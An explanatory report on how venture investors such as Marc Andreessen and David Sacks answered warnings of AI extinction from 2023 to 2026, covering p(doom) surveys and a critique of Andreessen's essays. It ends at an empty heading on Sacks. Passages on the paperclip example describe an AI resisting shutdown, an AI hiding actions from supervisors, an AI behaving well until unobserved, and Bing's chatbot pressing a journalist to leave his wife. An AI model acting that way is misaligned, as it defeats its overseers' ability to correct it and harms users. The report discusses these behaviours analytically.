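# How venture investors answered warnings of AI catastrophe, 2023 to 2026: stated probabilities, regulatory capture, China and open source

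## Who are these investors, and what would count as an estimate of the risk?

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies before anyone can tell whether they will succeed. From 2023 on, several of the best-known venture capitalists in the United States argued publicly against the idea that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, and against many of the bills that legislators drafted with that danger in mind. In the same years, some of the people who build the most advanced AI systems put the probability of such a catastrophe at 10% or more. In 2025 some of the investors took posts in the White House, and the dispute continued there.

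### How a venture firm makes its money

A venture firm raises a fund from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and spends it on stakes in start-ups. It typically charges about 2% of the fund each year and keeps about 20% of any profit. The profit comes late, when a bigger company buys the start-up or the start-up lists its shares on a stock exchange. Suppose a firm pays $10 million for a tenth of an AI company, and the company later sells for $2 billion. If later investors have not diluted the stake, it is worth $200 million, and the firm keeps $38 million of the $190 million profit. Most start-ups return little or nothing, so a fund depends on a few successes of this size.

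The sums in AI can be much larger. In July 2025 Andreessen Horowitz led a first funding round of $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, at a valuation of $12 billion. Anyone who holds shares in such a company could lose money if a law delays AI products or makes them more expensive to build. That gives investors a motive to oppose such a law, but they could still be right. The people who warn of extinction often own shares in AI companies too. When an Anthropic researcher spoke of the danger in September 2026, some readers took it for marketing ahead of the company's stock-market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

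### The people and their vocabulary

- Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z (an a, sixteen letters and a z), is the firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz launched in 2009. Its AI holdings include Mistral AI in France and Black Forest Labs in Germany.
- Marc Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founded Netscape. He sits on the board of Meta, and published lists of AI risk estimates credit him with a zero.
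- Ben Horowitz built the software company Opsware with Andreessen before they turned to investing.
- Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, invests in the software infrastructure on which other companies build. He earlier co-founded the networking company Nicira.
- David Sacks, an early PayPal executive, founded the firm Craft Ventures and co-hosts the podcast *All-In*. In 2025 he became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.
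- Sriram Krishnan led a16z's London office and then joined the White House as an adviser on AI policy.
- Bill Gurley was for many years a partner at Benchmark, an early backer of Uber.
- Vinod Khosla co-founded Sun Microsystems and runs Khosla Ventures, an early backer of OpenAI. He fits the group least well, and has quarrelled with Andreessen in public over open models.

These investors are not an organised group and disagree on some things, but they share much of their vocabulary. Andreessen's outlook is techno-optimism, the view that technological growth is the main source of human welfare and should face few restraints. In February 2024 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* also linked him with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that became prominent in 2023 and wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible. "Little Tech" is a16z's name for start-ups, as opposed to the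 large technology companies.

Regulatory capture, a term from economics, occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to govern, often by shutting out competitors. A related phrase, "Baptists and bootleggers", is the economist Bruce Yandle's name for an alliance between sincere supporters of a restriction and those who profit from it. In his example, Baptists supported laws closing liquor shops on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they gained the Sunday trade.

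A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. The investors usually call these models "open source", although a developer can release the parameters and keep the training data and code private. Federal preemption is a national rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters here because American states have written their own AI laws.

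### What p(doom) means

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. It overlaps with an older term, existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects from any cause. The term p(doom) seems to go back to a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. For years, people in that circle used it as half-joking shorthand.

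It spread in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and in May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind such systems, left Google and began to warn of the danger. The same month he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it too. With the heads of AI companies among the signatories, journalists started to ask how likely they thought extinction was.

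The answers are hard to compare because people who quote a p(doom) often have different events in mind. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what their makers intend, gave two figures in April 2023, either of which could fairly be reported as his p(doom). He put about 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% on an AI takeover. Estimates can be higher still for a milder event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050.

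The period matters as well: 10% within a decade is a far more alarming claim than 10% at any time in the future. So do the conditions. Some people give the chance of catastrophe *if* someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), while others fold in the chance that nobody does. Write S for the building of superintelligence this century. Then:

p(doom) = p(doom if S) × p(S) + p(doom if not S) × p(not S)

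Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of catastrophe if superintelligence is built, a 20% chance that anyone builds it this century, and no such danger from other AI. Her overall figure is 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%, so she can truthfully tell one interviewer 30% and another 6%.

### What researchers and industry leaders have said

The most quoted reference points come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Katja Grace, who leads the project, and her colleagues published the 2023 round as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They received responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and asked different groups differently worded questions about extinction. The table shows the results, with one row from the next round.

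| Year of answers | Event in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2024 | AI advances cause the same outcome, with no time limit | 10% | 18.3% |

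In every row the mean is well above the median, because a minority of very high answers pulls it up. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave the higher median. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but little can be concluded from a five-point gap between two of these medians.

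The latest survey round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the extinction figures come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). According to Portfolio, AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, so the figures predate nearly two years of rapid progress. The proper comparison is with the 2023 question that had the same wording. Between the two surveys, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when opinion has shifted only a little. I read this as at most a modest rise in concern.

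Both rounds cover only part of the profession. About 15% of the people Grace and her colleagues contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. Portfolio adds that employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its names from. It also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. The two findings are compatible, because a person can think a catastrophe 5% likely and still worry more about something else.

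Estimates also depend heavily on who gives them. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, give figures roughly ten times lower than specialists do. At the other end, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median answer in the 40% to 60% band to an adapted version of the 2023 question. That result probably mostly reflects who goes to such an event. Wording can matter even more. Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they were first shown the odds of other rare events. These differences give investors some reason to distrust all of these estimates.

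Three people's estimates are often cited. In September 2026 Axios gave Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction as 10% to 20%, and reported that Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%. Amodei's figure was 25%, but for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. His earlier range, which Axios reported in 2024, was 10% to 25% for AI destroying humanity, so he has not necessarily grown more worried. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade did not seem an unreasonable estimate, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it, as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the probability much lower, at below 0.01%.

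### Four kinds of statement

An investor can answer a warning about extinction without saying how likely he thinks extinction is. This report therefore separates four kinds of statement, using its own categories and invented examples.

1. A number or a range: "I'd put the chance that AI wipes us out this century at 1 or 2%."
2. A comparison with a known risk: "Over the next hundred years, a supervolcano is more likely to finish us off than AI is."
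3. A flat denial: "It's science fiction. It isn't going to happen."
4. An argument about something else, such as who gains from a rule, what the rule costs, or who else will build the technology: "The companies asking for licences are the ones that would get them."

In the rest of this report, a risk estimate is a statement of how likely a specified outcome is. It can be a number, a range or a comparison. The remark about the supervolcano counts because it sets an upper limit on the risk, which a geologist could roughly estimate. A flat denial does not count, because people say "it isn't going to happen" about anything from the impossible to the merely unlikely. An answer of "zero" does count, since it is a number, and it is a very strong claim.

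The remark about licences doesn't show how likely the speaker thinks extinction is, because someone who puts the chance at 20% could make it as easily as someone who thinks extinction impossible. The remark may still be true, and it may be an excellent reason to vote against a licensing law.

The same test applies to the warnings, and some of the best-known ones fail it. The signatories of the 2023 statement put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority but did not say how likely extinction was. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, did give an estimate, putting the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

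### Timeline, June 2023 to December 2026

- June 2023: Andreessen publishes the essay "Why AI Will Save the World".
- October 2023: Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety.
- February 2024: State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
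- December 2024: President-elect Trump picks Sacks and Krishnan for White House posts on AI.
- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's executive order.
- July 2025: The Senate removes a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- 2026: Trump appoints Andreessen to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.
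- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, and Hubinger backs him.
- November 2026: Kauk reports that 241 AI models, given the AI Impacts question, returned a median of 10%.

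## What did Andreessen's essays of 2023 say about extinction, and does the argument hold?

On 6 June 2023, about a week after Hinton, Amodei and Altman signed the statement on extinction risk, Andreessen (2023) responded with *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words. He wrote that AI would not destroy the world and might save it. Later that month, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asked him what he had been thinking when he wrote it. Andreessen replied that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels and was producing demands for new laws, and that he couldn't just let it continue.

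### The benefits and the five risks

Andreessen begins by arguing that smarter people do better at school and work, live longer and handle conflict better. He writes that people have used their intelligence to raise living standards by a factor of 10,000 over 4,000 years, though economic historians usually estimate a far smaller rise. He expects AI to improve all the same things because it lets people add machine intelligence to their own. He predicts that every child will have an infinitely patient tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator, that wages will rise, and that wars will kill fewer people because commanders will get better advice. He concludes that developing AI is a moral obligation.

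The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, objected that human intelligence has also produced instruments of destruction, which Andreessen leaves off his list. If AI multiplies what intelligence can do, it could multiply the harm as well.

Andreessen then takes up five fears in turn.

1. *Will AI kill us all?* No. He calls the idea a "category error" and compares the people who believe it to a cult.
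2. *Will AI ruin our society?* The fear here is of hate speech and misinformation. He accepts that every platform must restrict some content, but expects any system of restriction to grow until it censors whatever officials and activists dislike.
3. *Will AI take all our jobs?* No, because there is no fixed amount of work to share out. Machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and that spending creates new jobs. If AI did replace all human labour, prices would fall almost to zero.
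4. *Will AI lead to crippling inequality?* No, because the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everyone. Tesla sold an expensive sports car first and cheaper cars afterwards.
5. *Will AI help bad people do bad things?* Yes, "no question". His remedy is to enforce existing laws and to use AI for defence. He thinks a ban would fail, since AI is only mathematics and code, and enforcing one would take a world government that monitored every computer.

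Andreessen concedes a good deal in his fifth answer. One of his examples of something already illegal is making a biological weapon. A law against that does little to deter someone who is ready to die in the attempt, and a deadly enough weapon may leave nobody alive to prosecute him. Andreessen gives no reason to expect that AI will help defenders more than attackers, though he may be right that it will. A terrorist could also use an AI that has no wishes of its own, so even if Andreessen's answer to the first fear is correct, it rules out only one route to extinction.

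Andreessen also misuses the term "AI alignment", which he attributes to people who worry about social harms such as hate speech. It usually means the challenge of making sure that an AI's goals match our own, as the Berlin venture firm Point Nine defined it the following week in its reply, *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*. Because Andreessen treats alignment as a form of censorship, he never addresses the main technical argument for extinction risk, which is about an AI's goals.

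The June essay already made the three arguments that investors later relied on, so Andreessen did not turn to them after losing the debate about extinction. He warned that big AI companies would exploit the panic to obtain a government-protected cartel, called Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk, and wanted no regulatory barriers to open source "whatsoever". None of the three bears on how likely extinction is, which he addresses in his answer to the first fear.

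### Does a machine have to be alive to be dangerous?

Andreessen writes that AI is code and computers that people build, own and control, not a living being that billions of years of evolution have prepared to fight for survival. He says it has no wants or goals "because it's not alive", and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

A category error is the mistake of attributing to a thing a property that nothing of its kind could have, such as asking how much Tuesday weighs. Andreessen's charge is therefore much stronger than saying that extinction is unlikely. If he is right, no discovery about AI could make the fear reasonable.

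Andreessen defended the argument twice that month. On 16 June he discussed the essay with Martin Casado, his partner at a16z, in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023). According to a16z's summary, he argued that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced and that open markets rather than regulation should shape AI. In the other conversation, Thompson also mostly agreed with him but pressed harder, suggesting that chimpanzees, which now live in zoos, might once have told each other not to worry about humans.

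Andreessen answered that humans and chimpanzees both evolved through conflict and so inherit a readiness to fight, whereas people build AI as a tool, and it has only "what we design into it". This is a fair warning against picturing AI as a rival tribe, as much popular fear does, since nobody has reason to think that a chess program, for example, hates its opponents.

The chess program still wins, though, because it picks moves that reliably lead to checkmate, and its opponent loses whether or not the program "wants" to win. In this weaker sense, a machine has a goal if it steers towards some outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way. Point Nine's reply uses the best-known example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a very capable AI is told to make as many paperclips as possible and ends up turning all available matter, including people, into paperclips.

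Suppose a program divides a town's 100 units of electricity between a paperclip factory and a hospital. Each unit sent to the factory makes 1,000 paperclips, and the program's score is the number of paperclips. Sending the factory 60 units scores 60,000, while sending all 100 scores 100,000 and leaves the hospital without power. The program would do this without any hostility, because the hospital isn't part of the score. The owner can add the hospital, but then he has to think of everything else he cares about and add that too. If the program can also plan around its owner, a plan that lets him switch it off at noon will score lower than one that prevents him. Bostrom argues more generally that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running and gather resources, so it doesn't need the instincts that Andreessen rightly says it lacks.

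That is enough to refute Andreessen's claim of a category error, but it doesn't show that the danger is large. The paperclip story depends on a machine that pursues a single score without limit, controls a great many resources and can defeat any attempt to stop it. It is an open question whether anyone will build such a machine.

Andreessen's remark that people control AI doesn't answer the warning that they might lose control. In his rebuttal, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the scientists who built the nuclear plant at Chernobyl did not want it to melt down. The accident shows that a machine with no wishes of its own can do great harm against the wishes of everyone who runs it. (Patel's other example, a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, is weaker because nobody has established that the leak happened.) But Chernobyl didn't threaten the human species, so a warning of extinction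 needs a further argument about how powerful AI could become.

Engineers also don't design everything an AI does. They choose the structure of a neural network, the data and a measure of error, and then an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the error is small. As Jacobs observed, no one designed chatbots to invent court rulings and insist that they were real. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, urged a journalist to leave his wife, which no one at Microsoft had planned. Textbooks explain the mathematics of a neural network, but not what a particular network will do after training. This weakens Andreessen's claim to Thompson that anybody can understand AI from textbooks because it is largely matrix multiplication.

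One reader commenting on Patel's essay argued that training gives a model the goal of reducing its error in predicting the next word, and that further goals grow out of this one, perhaps including killing people. But evolution selected humans for having children, and plenty of humans use contraception, so a trained system need not pursue what its training rewarded. This isn't very reassuring, because it means that designers can't infer a system's goals from the target they trained it on.

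A reader who sided with Andreessen made a better version of the category-error argument. This reader wrote that today's AI systems are programs that run statistical models, that nothing shows they are on a path to a general intelligence beyond our own, and that regulating them now would be like regulating lasers in case someone builds one that burns through the Earth's core. This is a serious objection, and in 2023 many researchers would have agreed with some of it. It differs from Andreessen's in that it concerns how far current methods will go, which evidence can settle.

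### "So stupid that all it wants to do is make paperclips"

Andreessen answered the paperclip story directly when he spoke to Thompson. He said that anyone who accepts it has to believe the machine is such a genius that it can evade every control, make its own chips and manipulate anyone, yet so stupid that it cares only about paperclips. He called the move from one claim to the other a sleight of hand.

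Andreessen is attacking what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Andreessen takes a pointless goal to be a sign of low intelligence. But intelligence in this argument means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, which doesn't determine what the goal is. A brilliant chess player who devotes his life to the game isn't making a mistake in reasoning. To show that a sufficiently intelligent machine would give up its goal of making paperclips, Andreessen needs to explain why intelligence should lead to decent aims, and philosophers have argued over that for centuries without agreeing.

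Thompson noticed that Andreessen, like Bostrom, separates intelligence from motives, since he expects AI to become extremely intelligent without acquiring any drive of its own. If intelligence can exist without motives, it is hard to see why it couldn't also exist with the motives Bostrom describes. Andreessen did not really answer this. He compared Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to the Marxist theory of false consciousness, and said that it requires a machine to behave unlike any normal person or thing.

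Andreessen's stronger argument was that anyone could disprove the common claim that a dangerous AI would be incapable of moral reasoning by arguing about ethics with a chatbot. He was right that chatbots can reason about ethics. Language models also learn a great deal about human values from human writing, which made one old version of the fear look less plausible, that a machine would take its instructions literally because it had no understanding of what people value. But a system can model human values accurately without acting on them, just as con artists understand honesty well and use that understanding to deceive people.

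The essay's two descriptions of AI are also in tension. Jacobs complained that Andreessen promises tutors of infinite compassion and then, a few pages later, reminds readers that AI is only code. Andreessen could fairly reply that he meant compassionate behaviour, not feelings, and a child may well benefit from a tutor that acts patiently without feeling patience. But by the same reasoning, harmful behaviour is enough reason to worry about a machine, whether or not it feels malice.

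### Are the warnings untestable?

Andreessen's other main objection is that the warnings are not science. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He writes that almost the only reply he gets is that he can't prove a catastrophe won't happen. He told Thompson that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* extrapolates billions of years ahead without making a single falsifiable claim.

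Some of this is right. If people predict catastrophe and count every quiet year as consistent with the prediction, no amount of experience will change their minds. The question about the danger zone is also a good one, because legislators who want to regulate dangerous models have to answer it before they can say which models the law covers.

Andreessen's claim that "AI will not kill us" is also a prediction about the future, and he states it with great confidence. Thompson asked Andreessen what testable hypothesis supported his own position. Andreessen pointed to existing systems and asked whether they were seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of the Earth.

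They weren't, but that tells us very little, because hardly anyone had predicted that the chatbots of 2023 would. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that some future AI will escape human control. If she is right about that future AI, the chance that the chatbots of 2023 stay quiet is still, say, 99.9%. If she is wrong, it is 100%. By Bayes' rule, after a quiet year her estimate should be

(0.10 × 0.999) / (0.10 × 0.999 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 9.99%.

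A year without an uprising should change her estimate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Good or bad behaviour from a much more capable system would change it more.

Thompson later asked Andreessen whether anything could change his mind. Andreessen said he would reconsider if an AI woke up one day and decided on its own to do devious things, such as building its own chip plants or a fusion generator. He also said people should be alarmed if he died under mysterious circumstances and a money trail showed that an AI had hired the killer. He was at least partly joking, but he did name observations that would count against his view, as he had asked the other side to do.

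They also undermine the charge of a category error. No evidence could show that Tuesday has a weight, because days are not the kind of thing that can have one. Someone who can describe the evidence that would persuade him is treating the claim as a factual one that he finds very improbable. It then matters how improbable he thinks it is, and the June essay contains no figure.

His tests also have the practical fault of coming late. An AI that can pay for a murder through intermediaries has already got past the people who were supposed to control it. Researchers can look for earlier signs, for example by giving a model a task in a closed environment and seeing whether it hides its actions from its supervisors or interferes with an attempt to shut it down. These experiments can't prove that a future system will be safe or dangerous, but their results could surprise either camp.

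An untested claim about a catastrophe can still deserve some weight. No one has tested, or should test, the claim that an all-out nuclear war would kill more than a billion people. Analysts instead estimate the toll from things they can study separately, such as the size of the arsenals and the effect of soot on harvests. Estimates of AI risk rest on much less certain inputs, which is a reason to hold them loosely and to distrust any precise figure, including zero.

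Andreessen's more constructive argument, and probably his best, is that engineers build a thing, test it, learn what can go wrong and then find ways to contain it. He told Thompson that people did this with everything from fire to microchips, and that a society that had demanded proof of safety beforehand would be much poorer, with more of its children dying. Thompson added the example of nuclear power, which fear of accidents has held back despite its very good safety record compared with coal.

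Learning from mistakes requires people to survive them. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and engineers could change the next design, which would be impossible after a failure that killed everyone. The historical record can't reassure us much either, since no living person could look back on a record that included human extinction. Andreessen's argument holds only if AI fails in small ways before it can fail in a very large one. That may well happen, since a clumsy schemer will probably get caught before a competent one comes along. He also joked to Thompson that a new hostile AI would have to wait for chips, because Nvidia had sold out. The people who worry most expect instead that a capable system would behave well until it no longer had to. Much of the disagreement is about this possibility, which Andreessen's essay doesn't address.

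### The comparison with a cult

Before he turns to the five fears, Andreessen writes that questioning people's motives is not enough and that he will consider their arguments on the merits. He then gives more space to the motives of the people who fear extinction than to their arguments. He says some of them exaggerate the danger of their own work to make it seem important, as he thinks Robert Oppenheimer did after the atomic bomb, and others are paid to be afraid. He compares the movement as a whole to millenarian sects that expect an apocalypse, followed by a purified world in which the faithful are rewarded.

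The resemblance is real in places, since some of the writing foresees a single event that ends history. Some of the proposals were also extreme. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the danger for two decades, called in *Time* magazine for an international ban on large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. Andreessen attributes such demands to the believers in general, but most signatories of the statement on extinction had asked for nothing like them.

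Even if every one of them belonged to a cult, the paperclip example would be as good or as bad as before, because a cult can be right about a danger for poor reasons. Motives do matter when people rely on testimony. Someone who believes in the risk only because Hinton does should care whether Hinton is reliable. Andreessen told Thompson that scientists often have terrible judgment outside their own field, citing the nuclear physicists who campaigned against nuclear power. This has some force against the part of Point Nine's reply that relies on a list of "great minds", including Hinton and Stephen Hawking, but none against the reply's argument about goals. When Thompson asked why people should then listen to the man who made Netscape, Andreessen said that he was only one voice among many, and not the one forecasting doom.

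Andreessen invites readers to discount what safety researchers say because of who pays them. By that standard they should also discount his essay, since his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to figures from The Information that TIME repeated. It would be better to discount neither. Investors with much the same financial interest came to different conclusions about the essay. Point Nine's reply came from another investor in AI companies, who agreed completely with Andreessen about the benefits but still thought the risk serious. He said he would love to hear a compelling counterargument but had found mostly attacks on people. He recommended a response on Twitter by Albert Wenger, a partner at the New York venture firm Union Square Ventures.

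Thompson's last objection to the comparison concerned Andreessen's own optimism. Andreessen had told him that utopians and doomsayers both belong to a "totalizing" tradition, and that he himself held what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, in which imperfect people improve things a step at a time. Thompson objected that he didn't sound very constrained about the benefits. Andreessen answered that these too would arrive gradually and in many places at once. He may be right about that, but in his essay he looks forward to the cure of all diseases and to travel between the stars, which doesn't obviously fit with a distrust of sweeping predictions.

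Jacobs agreed with Andreessen that AI will not kill everyone, and saw no plausible way it might, but he thought the essay had failed to answer the question.

### What the Techno-Optimist Manifesto added

Four months later, on 16 October, Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). It covers technology and markets in general in a long series of short declarations, most of which begin "We believe". He looks forward to a population of 50 billion or more and a thousandfold increase in energy use, and he embraces "accelerationism", which he defines as the deliberate propulsion of technological development.

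The manifesto gives AI a large role, as a "universal problem solver" that will bring about an "intelligence takeoff", but it contains no new argument about extinction. The closest it comes is to declare that people have always been the masters of technology and always will be. That was the point in dispute in June, and the manifesto asserts it without arguing for it.

In June Andreessen had at least tried to explain why the fear of extinction was mistaken, but in October he listed it among the names of a campaign against technology. The technology news site 404 Media reported that his list of enemies included "existential risk" and "trust and safety", and Fortune (2023) noted that it also included regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels. He wrote that the enemies were bad ideas and not bad people. Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, counted 56 allies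 whom Andreessen cites and nobody who disagrees with him. The manifesto also had warm admirers, and the interviewer in Faster, Please!'s *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* said that he had yet to find a word in it that he disagreed with.

Andreessen drew most attention for writing that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), he was about to be a star guest at an AI forum that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had scheduled for 24 October.

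The argument is exaggerated, but part of it is sound. If AI will help cure diseases, some people will die during a delay who would otherwise have lived, and they count as much as the victims of an accident. Regulators can easily forget them because nobody knows their names. A writer at Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI in science and medicine to slow down. That reply is slightly too dismissive. The open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, was not aimed at medicine, but general-purpose models can be useful in medical research, and a long enough pause would probably have delayed some of it.

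A murderer means to kill. An official who holds back a new drug until its trials are finished may cause deaths if the drug works, and saves lives if it is poisonous. We might call her too slow, but we don't call her a murderer, even when we can estimate the number of deaths. Andreessen uses "murder" for deaths that follow from holding back AI, but Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* points out that he has no such name for deaths that follow from too little oversight.

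The Fortune writer asked a better question, about the lives that AI might end. If the calculation includes deaths caused by delay, it should also include the deaths that haste might cause, multiplied by their probability. Andreessen doesn't estimate that probability in the manifesto, so readers can't tell which number is larger.

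## Did any of them state a probability of catastrophe?

Andreessen put the probability at zero. His profile on X in 2023 included the line "p(Doom) = 0", Andrew Marantz reported in "Among the A.I. Doomsayers" in *The New Yorker* in March 2024. Sacks said on a podcast in May 2025 that the risk was above zero and probably much lower than 30%. In their remarks below, the others argued about evidence, motives or jobs and gave no figure.

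### How a line in a profile became an estimate

The line in Andreessen's short X bio doesn't specify an outcome, a period or a condition, so readers can't tell whether he meant extinction or something milder, or whether he meant this century or any time.

An online table of p(doom) figures now lists Andreessen at "0%", dated 19 June 2024. That is the day an editor of the table looked up Marantz's article. The article had come out on 11 March, and Andreessen had written the line the year before. The wrong date is a small mistake, but it could mislead anyone checking whether his view has changed, because it suggests that he reconsidered the question in mid-2024 and gave the same answer.

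The table also makes Andreessen's zero look like other entries that people reached in a very different way. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told Australia's ABC News in July 2023 that he put the chance of a catastrophe at around 20%. He saw a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then act against humanity on a large scale. Those two numbers multiply to a little over 25%, so something else must have lowered his figure. A critic can still dispute each estimate. Andreessen did not break his zero down this way, although his June 2023 essay gives some idea of why he chose it.

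### What a literal zero commits a person to

Bayes' rule describes how a probability should change when evidence comes in. Write H for the claim that AI will cause human extinction, and E for some new piece of evidence. Then:

p(H given E) = p(E given H) × p(H) / [p(E given H) × p(H) + p(E given not H) × p(not H)]

If p(H) is zero, the top line is zero whatever the evidence, so the answer is zero too. Suppose Ben starts with a probability of one in a million and Carla starts with zero. Both then see evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and later see two more independent pieces of evidence, each equally strong.

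| | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.0001% | 0% |
| After one sign | about 0.1% | 0% |
| After two signs | about 50% | 0% |
| After three signs | about 99.9% | 0% |

Ben began by thinking the danger absurdly remote, and three strong signs were enough to convince him. Carla could watch a thousand such signs and never move. (The rule breaks down if she sees something she had also thought impossible in a world without catastrophe, since the formula then divides zero by zero.)

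The statistician Dennis Lindley called the remedy Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Under the rule, people assign probabilities of zero and one only to claims that logic alone settles. The rule applies to high probabilities too. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has given figures as high as 99.999999%, would need evidence about 100 million times more likely in a world that survives than in one that doesn't before he lowered his estimate to even odds.

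Andreessen's argument that the fear of extinction is a category error would justify a probability of exactly zero. But when Thompson asked, Andreessen named evidence that would make him reconsider, and no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. Unless that answer was a joke, his real estimate was above zero, and the line in his profile meant "very small".

The difference between a small probability and zero matters a great deal when the harm is so large. Someone who rounds to whole percentages would write 0.4% as 0, which is harmless in most conversations. But a 0.4% chance of killing eight billion people means 32 million expected deaths, and it would justify spending an enormous amount on a perfect safeguard against extinction, whereas a true zero would not justify spending a dollar. A sceptic can fairly object that nobody can tell 0.4% from 0.004% here, and that multiplying a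 guess by eight billion only makes it look impressive. That is a good reason to distrust both the 32 million figure and an estimate of zero.

Other people who think the risk is tiny have expressed it more usefully. LeCun put it below 0.01% and said an asteroid was more likely to wipe us out. Grady Booch, an American software engineer, compared his estimate to the chance that all the oxygen in his room moves into one corner and suffocates him. Physics allows this, but nobody would see it happen in many lifetimes of the universe, so Booch is nearly as confident as Andreessen. But he has said what he means by "about zero", so readers can judge whether anyone could know that much about future machines.

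### Was the zero a slogan?

Andreessen wrote it in his profile, which suggests that he meant it to show which side he was on. He was taking sides publicly in the autumn of 2023. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) reports that he posted "E/acc!" when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that November. He also reposted a thread that began by telling "Doomer people" they had wasted their one chance on a ridiculous stunt.

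Some critics of the term p(doom) say that people quote a figure mainly to show that they belong to the group that takes AI risk seriously. If so, Andreessen's zero signalled that he belonged to the opposing side, and it makes little sense to apply Bayes' rule to it.

I think this is mostly right, but it doesn't make the line meaningless. The line is consistent with what he argued at length in June, and with the declaration in his October manifesto that people will always be the masters of technology. Nothing he wrote that year suggests he privately thought the danger substantial. He probably thought it too small to deserve anyone's attention and picked the bluntest way of saying so. It still counts as a stated number, but anyone who quotes it should add that it came from a profile, not from an answer to a question.

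### Sacks: above zero, and "much lower" than 30%

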